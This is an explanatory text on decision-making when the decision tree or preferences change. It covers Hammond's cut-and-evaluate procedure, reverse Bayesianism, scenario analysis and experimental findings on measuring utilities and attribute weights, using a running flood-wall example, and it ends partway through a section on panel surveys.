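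Hammond calls this kind of growth "enlivenment". His theory is for people who know that their model will need revising but can describe only part of what is missing. Sailors who never suspect that their tree is incomplete have no way to prepare, and sailors who could draw every addition beforehand would just have a larger ordinary tree.

### Cutting the tree and valuing what is cut

An agency deciding whether to deepen a village well might start with the costs of drilling and a stronger pump, and the effects on local prices for water, crops and labour. In Hammond's account, it may notice only after finishing this analysis that a deeper well could lower the water table under neighbouring villages. Before choosing, the agency should update its decision tree to include the option of paying for a groundwater survey first.

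Hammond's procedure repeats four steps:

1. Cut the tree wherever it becomes impractical to model further.
2. Give each cut branch a number, its subjective evaluation, which estimates the expected utility that a full analysis of the branch would have found.
3. Solve the shortened tree by backward induction, and make only the first choice.
4. Before the next choice, discard the branches that can no longer happen, and use the effort this saves to add detail and newly noticed possibilities to the rest.

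The arithmetic in the third step is the usual kind, except that some branches end in an estimate instead of an outcome.

To allow for surprises, Hammond inserts an extra chance event into a branch. Either the tree continues as drawn, or something else happens and leads to a new branch, which the planner may also have to cut. Suppose the town thinks there is a 0.2 chance that something it hasn't listed will overtake its plans. Let *L* be its evaluation of that branch if it has built the large wall, and *S* its evaluation if it has built the small one. The walls are then worth

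large: 0.8 × 0.656 + 0.2 × *L*

small: 0.8 × 0.716 + 0.2 × *S*

and the large wall is better if *L* exceeds *S* by more than 0.24. A council that expects the surprise to be a new source of floods might choose numbers that far apart. A council that expects new technology might put *S* above *L*, because a small wall is easier to alter.

Chess players can do better than guess the value of a position. Monte Carlo tree search, a form of which the program AlphaZero uses, estimates that value by simulating many ways the game could continue and averaging the results. This works because the rules never change and the program can play as many games as it needs, but the town can't repeat its next fifty years.

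Hammond's example of someone who skipped the fourth step also comes from chess. In 2006 the world champion Vladimir Kramnik moved his queen in a game against the program Deep Fritz, which checkmated him on the next move. Hammond suggests that Kramnik had planned the queen move several turns earlier and didn't check it again after the position changed. This is only one reading of the blunder, since Kramnik said he could not explain it.

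### What Hammond proves

Hammond had earlier used a consequentialist argument to derive expected utility maximisation in complete, finite trees. He extends the argument by treating each evaluation as one more outcome, whose utility is the evaluation itself. When a tree gains new outcomes, the decision-maker keeps two old outcomes as the fixed points of her utility scale and places each new one by comparing it with lotteries over them, as the traveller placed Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff. If she meets the same conditions as before, she maximises expected utility in the shortened and enriched trees too. The result covers trees that grow in finitely many steps and in which every listed event has positive probability.

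None of this tests the evaluations, though Hammond acknowledges that full rationality would require good reasons for them, as it would for the probabilities and utilities. Two councils that agree on every listed probability and utility could choose different values for *L* and *S*, build different walls, and both satisfy his theorem. He argues that his procedure is the best available to someone with limited time and foresight, but he doesn't prove that people who follow it get better results.

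Hammond does suggest one use for the evaluations. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that a planner who has built too little can add more later, while the effects of building too much may be permanent, so she should value an irreversible choice less because it removes later options. Hammond sees the precautionary principle, which tells governments to hold back from possibly harmful actions until the science is clearer, as one of many ways to make this adjustment. For the town, this is a reason to raise *S* relative to *L*. But he also quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who objects that the principle gives governments no guidance once they look at all the risks. A low wall also carries an irreversible risk, because people could drown in a flood during its first decade.

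### An analyst who knows every state

Many theories of limited awareness assume that the analyst has a complete list of states and the decision-maker does not. Minardi and Savochkin (2016), in *Subjective Contingencies and Limited Bayesian Updating*, describe a firm that will pay a dividend of $4 if demand is strong and it expands, $2 if demand is strong and it doesn't expand, and $1 if demand is weak. Expansion is expensive, so a low mid-year profit means either that the firm is expanding or that demand is weak.

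An investor will pay for an option that is worth something only if the dividend is $4, but after a report of low mid-year profit, she will pay no more than $1 for a share. No probability of the $4 dividend fits both choices. If it were zero, she wouldn't want the option, and if it were positive, she would pay more than $1 after the report. The analyst can infer that she thinks in cruder categories than his, in which low profit is simply bad news. Minardi and Savochkin prove that, under certain axioms, he can work out her categories from how information changes her choices.

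The method depends on the analyst's list being complete. It also assumes that news never makes the investor notice a new possibility, so it describes an investor whose view of the world stays limited. Hammond considers it unreasonable to suppose that such an all-knowing analyst exists even for chess, which has fixed rules.

### Keeping the old odds

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, let the list of states grow with a person's knowledge. Each state assigns one of the outcomes she knows about to every act she knows about, so two acts and two outcomes make four states. If she discovers a third outcome, there are nine. If she discovers a third act instead, there are eight, because each old state splits in two.

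She may also discover a link between an act and an outcome when she already knew of both but not of the link. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realising that mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The doctors could have imagined that the bowls caused fever, but in effect they gave that possibility a probability of zero, which Bayes's theorem can never raise.

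Karni and Vierø's rule covers all three kinds of discovery. For any two old states *s* and *t* that had positive probability,

new P(*s*) ÷ new P(*t*) = old P(*s*) ÷ old P(*t*).

New possibilities reduce the probabilities of the old ones by the same proportion. If a new act has split the old states, this rule applies to the groups of states that replace them. The rule is called "reverse Bayesianism" because a person who later ruled out the new states would get her old probabilities back. It follows from the axioms of expected utility and consistency conditions, which require that a discovery not change her preferences among acts where only the old states matter.

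Suppose the town learns that the dam upstream could fail, and assigns failure a probability of 0.1. The probabilities of rising and unchanged risk fall from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.36 and 0.54, keeping their ratio of two to three. If the dam failed, the large wall would score 0.8 on protection and the small wall 0, with habitat scores as before. The large wall would then have a utility of 0.56 and the small wall 0.32, and the town should switch to the large wall if the probability of failure is above 0.2. The rule doesn't determine the probability of failure. Karni and Vierø accept this, and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where a prior comes from either.

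Even the fixed ratio can be wrong. If the town learns that the dam's operators have been releasing extra water, which would explain recent high readings on its gauges, it should think rising risk less likely relative to unchanged risk than it did before. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have criticised the rule by describing exceptions to it. Hammond, whose enriched trees obey the rule, thinks their cases indicate what theories restricted to this kind of growth leave out. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relaxed the theory so that discovering a new outcome can also rule out some old states.

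Karni and Vierø (2014) consider a person who expects to discover things that she can't yet imagine. She assigns a probability to finding an unknown outcome and a utility to that outcome, although it may not exist. Hammond objects to such theories because they still place every discovery within one enlarged set of states, while his trees may keep growing in ways that no single model covers. The practical difference for the town is small, because under either theory it must judge how likely a surprise is and how good or bad it would be, and neither provides a method for making these judgments.

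### Separate analyses for separate futures

A planner who distrusts such numbers can avoid combining the futures. In scenario-focused decision analysis, associated with the decision analyst Simon French, the analyst describes several futures and carries out a full SEU analysis within each. The analyst assigns probabilities to the uncertainties within a future, but not to the futures themselves. The decision-makers then compare and discuss the results.

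The town might consider three futures. In one, little changes. In another, young families move in and give protection a weight of 0.8. In the third, farmers drain land upstream, which raises the probability of rising flood risk to 0.7. As before, the town can extend a small wall later, at a loss of 0.05.

| Future | Large wall | Small wall, extended if worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Little changes | 0.656 | 0.716 |
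| Families move in | 0.808 | 0.758 |
| Farmers drain the land | 0.638 | 0.608 |

Savage's axioms justify each row when they are applied within one future at a time. If the town also applied all six axioms to acts whose outcomes depend on which future occurs, his theorem would give it probabilities for the futures. To avoid those probabilities, the town has to give up at least one axiom for such comparisons. Completeness is the natural one to drop because it is already hard to defend for difficult public choices. The town can still rule out an option that is worse than another in every future, but this rules out neither wall.

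The choice between the walls then depends on the council's judgement of how likely each future is. If the futures are equally likely, the large wall is better by 0.007. If the first has a probability of one half and the others one quarter each, the small wall is better by 0.010. A council that refuses to give probabilities may still be influenced by how likely each future seems, but it does not have to defend that view. Averaging the rows also requires a common scale for the two weights, which is not needed to compare the walls within a row.

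The comparison also depends on which futures the analyst includes. Without the first one, the large wall would have been better in every row. Hammond writes that firms such as Shell have practised scenario planning by choosing futures that could affect the decision, whether or not they are the most likely. This guards against ignoring an unlikely disaster, but it also means that the number of futures favouring an option is no evidence for it. The scenarios will also omit any event that nobody thinks of.

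### When a change of taste makes up for a mistake

In Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod's *Coping with Complexity* (1984), the missing item is theft. A factory manager divides a fixed number of labour hours between production and maintenance, and wants as much output as possible. If *x* is the hours spent on production, she believes that

output = *b* × *x* − *x*²,

and she estimates *b* from the latest result. In fact, thieves take a fixed amount each period, which her formula leaves out.

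Suppose the true *b* is 100 and the thieves take 800. The best choice is 50 hours, which leaves an output of 1,700. If the manager starts at 20 hours and keeps adjusting, she settles at 40 hours and an output of 1,600. At that point she estimates that *b* is 80, and for that value her formula gives 40 hours as the best choice and 1,600 as the output. Her results match her predictions exactly, so she never finds out that her formula is wrong.

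Cohen and Axelrod then let her develop a taste for production work. She adds *w* to her utility for each hour of it, and *w* changes when output differs from what she expected. It goes up if she has raised production hours and done better than expected, or cut them and done worse, and it goes down in the other two cases. From the same start, *w* rises to about 6, and she settles at about 44 hours and an output of 1,663. Her new taste recovers more than half of the output she was losing because of her mistaken belief. The comparison uses output alone, because otherwise she would get credit just for enjoying production hours.

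Something similar could happen in the town. If the true probability of rising flood risk is 0.7, a town with a weight of 0.6 on protection should build the large wall. A town that wrongly believes the probability is 0.4 will build it only if its weight rises above two thirds. Residents who become more anxious about safety after a flood could therefore make the right choice without correcting their belief.

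The result shows that changing one's utility can help for many starting values, but not all. How well the change works depends on the size of the theft and the hours the manager starts with. Cohen and Axelrod chose the formula for changing *w* as an illustration, without evidence that real managers' tastes follow it. A manager who discovered the theft would do better still, since she could reach the full 1,700. If the thieves stopped, nothing would surprise the manager with the acquired taste any more, so she would keep it. She would work 53 hours and produce 2,491, while a manager who had kept her original utility would produce 2,500.

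### New outcomes or new priorities

Karni and Vierø's theory doesn't allow this kind of change. Their axiom of invariant risk preferences requires a person to rank lotteries over the old outcomes the same way before and after a discovery, so the discovery can add utilities for new outcomes but can't revise the old utilities. Hammond likewise extends the old utility function to new outcomes without altering it.

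Whether a real case fits this assumption depends partly on how the analyst describes the outcomes. Suppose the town builds the large wall, finds that it hides the river from the main street, and comes to dislike it. The analyst can describe the same residents and choices in two ways. If "a wall that hides the river" counts as a new outcome, the town has discovered that outcome and its old utilities haven't changed. If the outcome is just "a large wall", its utility has fallen.

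Hammond's treatment of Paul's idea of transformative experience raises the same issue. If an experience only teaches a person something, the enriched tree needs new states or new probabilities. If it also changes her core preferences, Hammond notes that some economists would include her personal characteristics in the description of each outcome, though he leaves the details to later work. Including them keeps the utility function formally fixed, but someone still has to compare her life as she is now with her life as the person she might become.

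Mathematical argument can expose some mistakes about changing priorities, such as a naive plan that turns out worse by both the old weight and the new one. But the town can't work out from mathematics alone how far its residents' priorities will move, or whose priorities should count when they do. To judge whether a recorded rise from 0.6 to 0.7 is a change in priorities at all, the town also needs to know how much the same residents' answers vary when their priorities stay the same.

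## Experiments on measuring utilities and weights

Analysts usually learn people's weights by asking them, and experiments show that the answers depend partly on how the analysts ask, even within a single afternoon.

### Four ways to ask

Suppose the worst outcome on the town's protection scale is a decade in which 200 homes flood, and the best is a decade in which none do. An interviewer can find a resident's score for 110 flooded homes by probability equivalence, the method that gave Bangkok a utility of 0.75. He offers her a choice between 110 flooded homes for certain and a lottery that gives no flooded homes with probability *p* and 200 otherwise. He varies *p* until she finds the two equally good. If that happens at *p* = 0.5, then 110 flooded homes score 0.5.

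With certainty equivalence, the analyst fixes the lottery and varies the certain outcome. He offers the decision maker a 50% chance of no flooded homes and a 50% chance of 200, and asks what certain number would be just as bad. If she says 110, that outcome again scores 0.5. He can then offer even chances of none and 110 to find the outcome that scores 0.75, and continue until he has enough points to draw a curve. The two methods must give the same curve for someone who maximises expected utility.

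To compare protection with habitat, which neither method does, the interviewer can ask a trade-off question. He describes one design with the best habitat and the worst protection, and another with the worst habitat, then varies the second design's protection until the respondent finds the two equally good. If that happens when the second design's protection scores 0.67, the full range of habitat is worth 0.67 times the full range of protection.

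Swing weighting gets the same ratio more directly. The resident imagines a town with the worst level of both attributes and says which one she would raise to its best level first. She picks protection, and the interviewer gives that improvement 100 points. She then gives 67 points to raising habitat from its worst level to its best. Dividing each score by the total of 167 gives weights of 0.60 for protection and 0.40 for habitat.

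*Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) describes trade-off questions as sometimes complex and seldom realistic. Many analysts preferred Ward Edwards's SMART, a quicker technique in which a person gives 10 points to the least important attribute and rates the others as multiples of it. But a person can answer "how important is habitat?" without thinking about how much habitat is at stake.

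### Why new options require new weights

A weight has to change with the range of its attribute, as it did when a new design doubled the range of the habitat scale. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt derive the general correction. If the range of one attribute's utility changes by a factor *T*, and its old weight was *w*, then

new weight = *Tw* ÷ (*Tw* + 1 − *w*),

and the other weights are divided by the same denominator. If the town's habitat range halves, *T* is 0.5 and the weight on habitat falls from 0.40 to 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. The weight on protection rises to 0.75. In terms of swings, the improvement in habitat is now worth 33.5 points instead of 67, while the improvement in protection is still worth 100.

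A town that skips this correction can build the wrong wall. Suppose the more ambitious plans for the river fall through. On the old habitat scale, the best option left scores 0.7, the worst scores 0.2, and the small wall's score falls from 0.8 to 0.5. When the remaining range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the large wall scores 0 for habitat and the small wall scores 0.6. With the correct habitat weight of 0.25, the large wall leads by 0.720 to 0.645. With the old habitat weight of 0.4, the small wall leads by 0.636 to 0.576. Residents who adjusted only a third of the way, to a habitat weight of 0.35, would still choose the small wall.

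### How far people adjust

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people adjust their weights themselves when an attribute's range changes. They asked 24 psychology students at the University of Southern California to evaluate five apartments and five sites for a liquefied natural gas plant, each described by six attributes. The students then repeated both tasks with a different range for one attribute. For example, the highest number of break-ins a year was 20 in one version and 15 in the other. The researchers instructed them in writing to take ranges into account. Four students couldn't follow the procedure, and the other 20 did not adjust their weights properly.

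This was a demanding test because the correct change was small. If utility falls steadily with each break-in, a student who gave break-ins a weight of 0.30 over the longer range should have given them about 0.24 over the shorter one. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with only two attributes of a car. They doubled the range of one and asked participants directly whether the weights should change, and most said no. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggested that people have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance, and see no reason to abandon it when the list of options changes.

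Later researchers measured the adjustment with an index that is 1 when people change their weights as much as the theory requires and 0 when they do not change them at all. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects the results. Von Nitzsch and Weber, who devised the index, found values from 0.17 to 0.75 with a mean of 0.34, and Gedenk and Sattler later found the same mean. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) reports that people adjusted more when the analyst inferred their weights by regression than when they stated ratios of importance directly.

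The wording of the question strongly affects how sensitive people's weights are to attribute ranges. Fischer (1995) compared three methods in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*. The range sensitivity index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 with trade-off questions. Fischer argued that people respond to ranges when the task makes them compare a specific change in one attribute with a specific change in another.

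Weber and Borcherding (1993) reviewed this research in *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making* and, by Monat's account, concluded that analysts should avoid methods based on judgments of importance. Monat argues instead that people do have stable ideas of importance and that analysts should change the scales. In his example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and chooses among three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The cheapest, a Cavalier, is no better than either rival in any other respect. If the price scale runs from the cheapest car to the most expensive, the Cavalier scores 7.0 and the most expensive car, an Accord, scores 3.0. (Monat prints 0.3, but his figures give 3.0.) With the weights he calculates for an index of 0.62, about what Fischer found for swing weighting, the Cavalier still wins by about 5.1 to 4.9. Fully adjusting the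 weights would put the Accord far ahead.

Monat's remedy is a global scale, with ends based on the buyer's experience or aspirations rather than the options on offer. Someone shopping for a television might set $4,000 as the best price and $6,000 as the worst, and keep those ends whatever models the shop has. The town's scales are similar, since their ends come from a wider set of outcomes than the two walls. Fixed ends help a town that will measure its weights more than once, because a new design can't change the weights unless it falls outside the scale.

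Monat also advises against combining a global scale with swing weighting, arguing that this accounts for the range twice. That objection doesn't follow from the weighted sum, in which a weight always refers to a whole range. Swing weighting measures this weight by asking about the change from one fixed end of the range to the other. A general rating of importance measures it only if the person happens to be thinking of the same two ends.

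### Dividing an attribute, and changing the form of the answer

The weight people give an objective can also depend on how many attributes describe it. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives, each described by either one attribute or two. An objective tended to receive more total weight when it was split into two attributes.

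This effect could change which wall the town builds. Suppose residents would give protection 100 points and habitat 67, so that protection has a weight of 0.60. If the survey splits protection into homes and shops, consistent answers for the two parts would add up to 100. If residents instead give 80 points to homes and 60 to shops, and still give habitat 67, protection has 140 of the 207 points, a weight of 0.68. That is above the two-thirds threshold, so the recommendation switches from the small wall to the large one. A council that used one heading in its first survey and two in its second could easily mistake this change for growing concern about floods.

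People may even reverse their ranking of two options when they are asked for their preference in a different form. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. One bet in a typical pair gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The other gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Students first chose a bet from each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

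No single utility function for money fits such answers if both are accurate reports of preference. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, mention anchoring as a proposed explanation. In this explanation, a person naming a price starts from an obvious number, here the $16 prize, and doesn't move far enough away from it. She doesn't need to start from a sum of money when she chooses between the bets. A town could get similarly inconsistent answers if it asked residents to choose between two walls in one survey and to say what each wall was worth to them in the next.

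Probability equivalence and certainty equivalence should give the same utilities, but often they do not. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, used people's answers to one kind of question to set up the other kind, so that a consistent person would return to the starting number. People's answers differed systematically from that number. For gains, probability equivalence tended to make people look more risk-averse than certainty equivalence did.

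One explanation is that people treat a fixed certain sum as a reference point. Someone comparing a certain $90 with a chance of $200 may think of the $90 as already hers, so winning nothing feels like a loss. She then demands better odds than her answers would imply if the interviewer had fixed the odds and asked her to name the certain sum.

A respondent may also give probabilities more or less weight than their stated values. If she finds $10 for certain as good as a 60 per cent chance of $20, an analyst who assumes expected utility will give $10 a utility of 0.6. But she may value money in proportion to its amount and treat 60 per cent as though it were 50. An interviewer who uses even chances throughout at least keeps this distortion the same from one question to the next, whereas with probability equivalence the probability varies, so the distortion can vary too.

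### Predicting later preferences

A sophisticated planner has to forecast what she will want, and experiments suggest that her present state affects the forecast. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some would receive it in the late afternoon, when people are usually hungry, and others just after lunch. The researchers also varied whether the workers were hungry when they chose. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack.

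| | Hungry when choosing | Not hungry when choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Snack due in the late afternoon | 78 | 56 |
| Snack due after lunch | 42 | 26 |

The workers allowed for how hungry they would be, since more of them chose unhealthy snacks for the late afternoon. But their hunger on the day they chose also changed the share choosing unhealthy snacks by 16 to 22 percentage points, even though that hunger would have passed by the time the snack arrived.

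Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, give a formula for this tendency:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × true later utility + α × present utility.

A person with α = 0 predicts her future tastes perfectly, and one with α = 1 assumes that her tastes will never change. A person with α between 0 and 1 gets the direction of the change right but underestimates its size.

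Even moderate projection bias can make sophisticated planning fail. Suppose the town's weight on protection is 0.6 today and will be 0.8 in ten years. If its projection bias α is 0.5, it predicts a future weight of 0.7. The later council will extend a small wall only if its weight is above about 0.72, so the town expects no extension and builds the small wall. The later council's weight is actually 0.8, so it extends the wall. The town has used backward induction correctly but ends up with the same plan as the naive town, which is worse than building the large wall under both weights. The same happens for any α above about 0.4.

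We can't infer a town's α from the snack experiment. The office workers had been hungry and full thousands of times and still made the error. Residents who have never lived through a serious flood have less experience to learn from. But a passing appetite may distort a forecast more than a settled opinion about rivers does.

### Consistency checks and games

Analysts who interview people face to face usually look for inconsistencies in their answers and ask about them. Aubert, Schmid and Lienert (2023), in *Can online interfaces enhance learning for public decision-making?*, tested whether an online survey can do this without an analyst. The survey covered wastewater in rural Switzerland, with ten objectives and six possible systems, from repairing the local treatment plant to treating waste in people's homes. The final sample was 769 people from German-speaking Switzerland, none of whom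 claimed to know much about wastewater.

The experiment had four versions of the survey. Two were games in which the respondent ran for mayor of an invented town and met animal characters who each argued for one objective. Two included "learning loops", in which respondents gave weights by swing weighting and again by trade-off questions, saw the two sets side by side, and could change their answers. They could also compare the ranking of systems implied by their weights with a ranking they had made earlier by overall impression.

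Both features helped people learn facts slightly better. Scores on a ten-point test about the objectives rose by 1.5 points on average. The rise was about 0.55 points greater with the game and 0.39 greater with the loops. Together, the two features explained less than 2 per cent of the differences between respondents.

The loops did not clearly improve the weights themselves. Respondents who went through them were slightly less confident in their stated preferences (3.14 compared with 3.29 on a five-point scale) and reported more mental effort. Suspicious answers were also far more common with the loops, where 40 of 372 respondents either weighted all ten objectives almost equally or put nearly all the weight on one, compared with 2 of 397 without them. In the study's regression, the loops were not a good predictor of these patterns, but the difference in counts is too large to dismiss. Some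 respondents may have resolved conflicts between two sets of weights by making all the weights nearly equal, which would make their answers more consistent but not more accurate.

The game also led some players to forget that the survey was about their own preferences and to act as mediators between the characters. Their weights describe a compromise they think others would accept. Many people also gave up. The final sample included 56 per cent of those who started the plain survey and 20 per cent of those who started the game with loops, although a server failure caused some of the losses. Aubert and colleagues collected the data for the plain versions in the spring of 2021 and for the games that autumn, so differences between the seasons may explain some of the game's apparent effects. They still recommend consistency checks, but simpler ones, such as asking people whether they agree that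 improving one objective matters more than improving another.

### Updating answers when the problem changes

In a negotiation, the list of issues often changes after an analyst has measured each party's preferences. Lenz and Schoop, in *Assessment of Multi-Criteria Preference Measurement Methods for a Dynamic Environment*, point out that the preferences may also change while the list stays the same. According to the psychological theories they cite, negotiators value an offer more once they have chosen it, and find an option more attractive when they are about to lose it.

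Lenz and Schoop examined six interactive methods, most of which choose each question based on earlier answers. They asked whether a user could add or remove an attribute without starting again, and whether she could revise an answer because her preferences had changed. None of the methods provided for adding or removing attributes. Four could take in new comparisons, but none could delete outdated answers, so a user's old and new preferences would be mixed together. Another method treated inconsistent answers as errors and removed the options that would allow them, so a user who had changed her mind could not select her new preference.

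Lenz and Schoop judged Adaptive Self-Explication the best method to build on. A person rates the levels of each attribute, ranks the attributes, and then divides points between pairs of attributes that the software selects as most informative. Because these steps are separate, an analyst could discard the answers about one attribute and ask only those questions again. The whole procedure took people about eight minutes in one earlier comparison, so even repeating all of it would not be a great burden. Lenz and Schoop took such figures from other researchers' studies and did not test any of the six methods on people whose preferences had changed.

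### Choosing the most informative question

In *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, Chen, Liu and Xu (2026) show how to find a person's utility function for money with well-chosen questions. The method starts with every curve that rises from 0 at the worst outcome to 1 at the best, is concave like a risk-averse person's, and is nowhere steeper than a limit *L*. Each question offers a guaranteed outcome or a lottery between the best and worst outcomes, as in probability equivalence, but the person only has to choose one. The software then removes every curve that conflicts with that choice.

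The software asks about the outcome where the remaining utility curves differ most. With *L* = 10 and outcomes running from 0 to 1, this is 0.1 at the start, where the utility could be anything from 0.1 to 1. The software sets the lottery's chance of the best outcome at the midpoint of that range, 0.55. If she prefers the certain 0.1, its utility must be at least 0.55, and if she prefers the lottery, it can be at most 0.55. Either answer halves the range of possible utilities for that outcome. The software then repeats the procedure at the outcome where the remaining curves now differ most.

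Chen and colleagues prove that the remaining curves converge to the true one, but the guarantee is weak for practical purposes. With *L* = 10, their formula requires about 4,400 questions to guarantee an error below 0.1 everywhere. The method did much better in simulations. The range of possible curves was narrow after 80 questions, and over 50 questions it shrank faster than with three older methods.

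The simulated people in these experiments never made a mistake, and their utility functions never changed. Both assumptions matter because the software never restores a curve it has removed. Suppose a real investor prefers the certain 0.1 today, so the software removes every curve with a value below 0.55 at that point. If she then loses her job and her utility for 0.1 falls to 0.4, no further question can lead the software to her new preference. A single careless answer could also make the software remove her true curve. To follow her over several years, an analyst would have to discard her old answers after a set time or start again.

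An analyst who needs only a decision can often stop asking questions long before the utilities are known precisely. *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems* (Benabbou and Perny, 2017) combines questioning with backward induction. The analyst starts with all the utility functions that fit what the person has already said, and finds the plans that could be best under at least one of them. If several plans remain, the analyst asks a question that helps to decide between them, and stops when one plan is sure to be close to the best.

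Suppose the town has decided to watch the river for ten years before it builds. After a wet decade, it should build the large wall if its weight on protection is above about 0.59, while after a dry one the threshold is about 0.77. If residents say that the weight is between 0.60 and 0.75, the town should build the large wall after a wet decade and the small one after a dry decade, and it doesn't need to measure the weight more precisely.

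A town that wants a baseline for detecting later changes in its priorities has to ask more questions than its present decision requires. If it records only that the weight is between 0.60 and 0.75, it can't detect a move from 0.62 to 0.71. If the next survey puts the weight between 0.75 and 0.85, the true change could be anything from almost nothing to 0.25.

### Whether the questions find preferences or create them

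Chen and colleagues assume that the person has a true utility function before being asked the first question. Aubert and colleagues assume that people construct their preferences as they work through a decision, rather than simply retrieving them from memory. One of Aubert and colleagues' respondents wrote, "I have not yet reflected about preferences in wastewater management!"

Some experiments on ranges support the idea that people have existing preferences. In Monat's summary, Beattie and Baron (1991) found that weights did not respond to ranges in five of six experiments, and they suggested that people have "true" weights that stay the same in different contexts. The range had a substantial effect in the sixth experiment, where the attributes were leadership and interpersonal skills on arbitrary scales that nobody could relate to past experience. People may therefore have settled values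 for familiar subjects but need to work them out for unfamiliar ones.

But if people don't adjust their weights when ranges change, that is weak evidence that they have true weights. A person with a precise utility function would have to change her weights with the range for them to keep describing what she wants. A general attitude, such as "safety comes first", seems to stay fixed, but it isn't specific enough to choose between two walls. William Goldstein (not the statistician Michael Goldstein) found in 1990 that graduate students did change their weights when the range of apartment rents changed, and he concluded that people don't keep to a fixed idea of importance.

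Preference reversals and the effects of splitting are easier to explain if people construct their answers, because they then draw partly on the form of the question. But these findings don't rule out existing preferences. A person may know what she wants and still translate it badly into prices or points, much as she may know how hot a room feels and guess the temperature wrong.

The two views lead to different advice about measuring weights again. If residents already have preferences, each interview measures the same preferences imperfectly, so the analyst should use several methods, average their results, and improve the questions between surveys. If residents construct their preferences when asked, an average across methods may not describe what anyone wants. The analyst should then keep the wording, order and list of attributes identical, so that the procedure affects both measurements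 in the same way.

On the constructive view, the first interview may also change the residents. Someone who spends an hour trading off flood protection against habitat may form an opinion she wouldn't otherwise have had and bring it to the second interview. An analyst can check for this by also interviewing a similar group for the first time at the later date. If the newcomers give protection the same weight as the returning residents, the earlier interview probably had little lasting effect. The check is useful on either view, because people may repeat answers they remember just to seem consistent.

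Memory can't replace a record of the first interview. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to recall their own predictions about events that had since taken place. People remembered having thought the events more likely than they had said at the time. If residents' memories of their priorities are no better, asking them in ten years how much they used to care about floods will produce answers influenced by the floods they have had since.

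### From an afternoon to ten years

These experiments help a town judge how large a change in a weight has to be before it deserves attention. A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 is weak evidence that priorities have changed if the second survey divided protection into two headings, used a different method, or covered a new range of designs. It is stronger evidence if both surveys used the same questions and scales. Even then, the experiments don't show how far such a weight would normally drift in ten years, and most of them tested students or online volunteers who had no stake in the options.

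These experiments were too short to capture events that might change what people want, such as having a child, losing a house to a flood or growing old. Researchers can make a participant hungry or ask her to imagine being a parent, but hunger is temporary, and imagining parenthood produces only a forecast, which projection bias may distort. A participant who gives protection a weight of 0.6 twice in one afternoon might give it 0.8 ten years later, and researchers would have to ask her again then to find out.

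## Surveys that ask the same people more than once

In a panel survey, researchers ask the same people the same questions at several dates. The town with the flood wall could ask a group of residents today and again in five years how they weigh protection against habitat, then compare each person's answers. If a resident gives protection more weight the second time, the change could still reflect new priorities, new information or an inconsistent answer. A rise in the average weight could come solely from a change in who answered.

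### A true weight and an error

A simple model treats each answer as the sum of two parts:

stated weight = true weight + error.

The error covers whatever affects the answer but has nothing to do with the resident's priorities, such as a misread question or a habit of rounding to the nearest ten points. Between two surveys,

change in stated weight = change in true weight + second error − first error.

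The town observes only the left-hand side, so it can't tell how much of one resident's change is real. Asking more residents doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true weights, and vary equally at both dates. Then, across the residents,

variance of stated changes = variance of true changes + 2 × variance of the error,

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the stated changes have a standard deviation of 0.10, their variance is 0.010. Perhaps nobody's priorities changed, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.07. Perhaps everyone answered perfectly, and the true changes have a standard deviation of 0.10. Every mixture of the two fits the data equally well.

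A shift in the average is easier to interpret. If 100 residents raise their weights by 0.10 on average, their random errors, with the same standard deviation of 0.10, mostly cancel and leave a standard error of only 0.01. But errors that push everyone the same way don't cancel. A reworded question could cause such an error, as could news of a flood elsewhere in the week of the second survey.

A third survey helps separate real drift from error, because drift builds up over time while the error in comparing two surveys stays the same however far apart they are. Suppose the variance of the changes in stated priorities is 0.010 over five years and 0.013 over ten. If priorities drift at a steady rate, and each five-year step is independent of the last, drift adds 0.003 every five years. The other 0.007 of the five-year variance, or 70 per cent, is error.

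Errors also produce reversals across three surveys, which a lasting change in priorities does not. If a resident overstates her weight in the second survey, it appears to rise and then fall back, so with noise alone the largest rises tend to come before the largest falls.

These calculations go wrong if priorities change in jumps, or if residents remember their earlier answers and repeat them. The town could instead estimate the error by questioning some residents again after a week or two, before their priorities have had much time to change, though residents are even more likely to remember and repeat their answers after so short a gap.

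### New information and new respondents

To check whether new information changed the weight, the survey has to cover what each resident believes, such as how much damage she expects when 110 homes flood, as well as what she wants. If her weight has changed but her beliefs haven't, new information is a less likely explanation.

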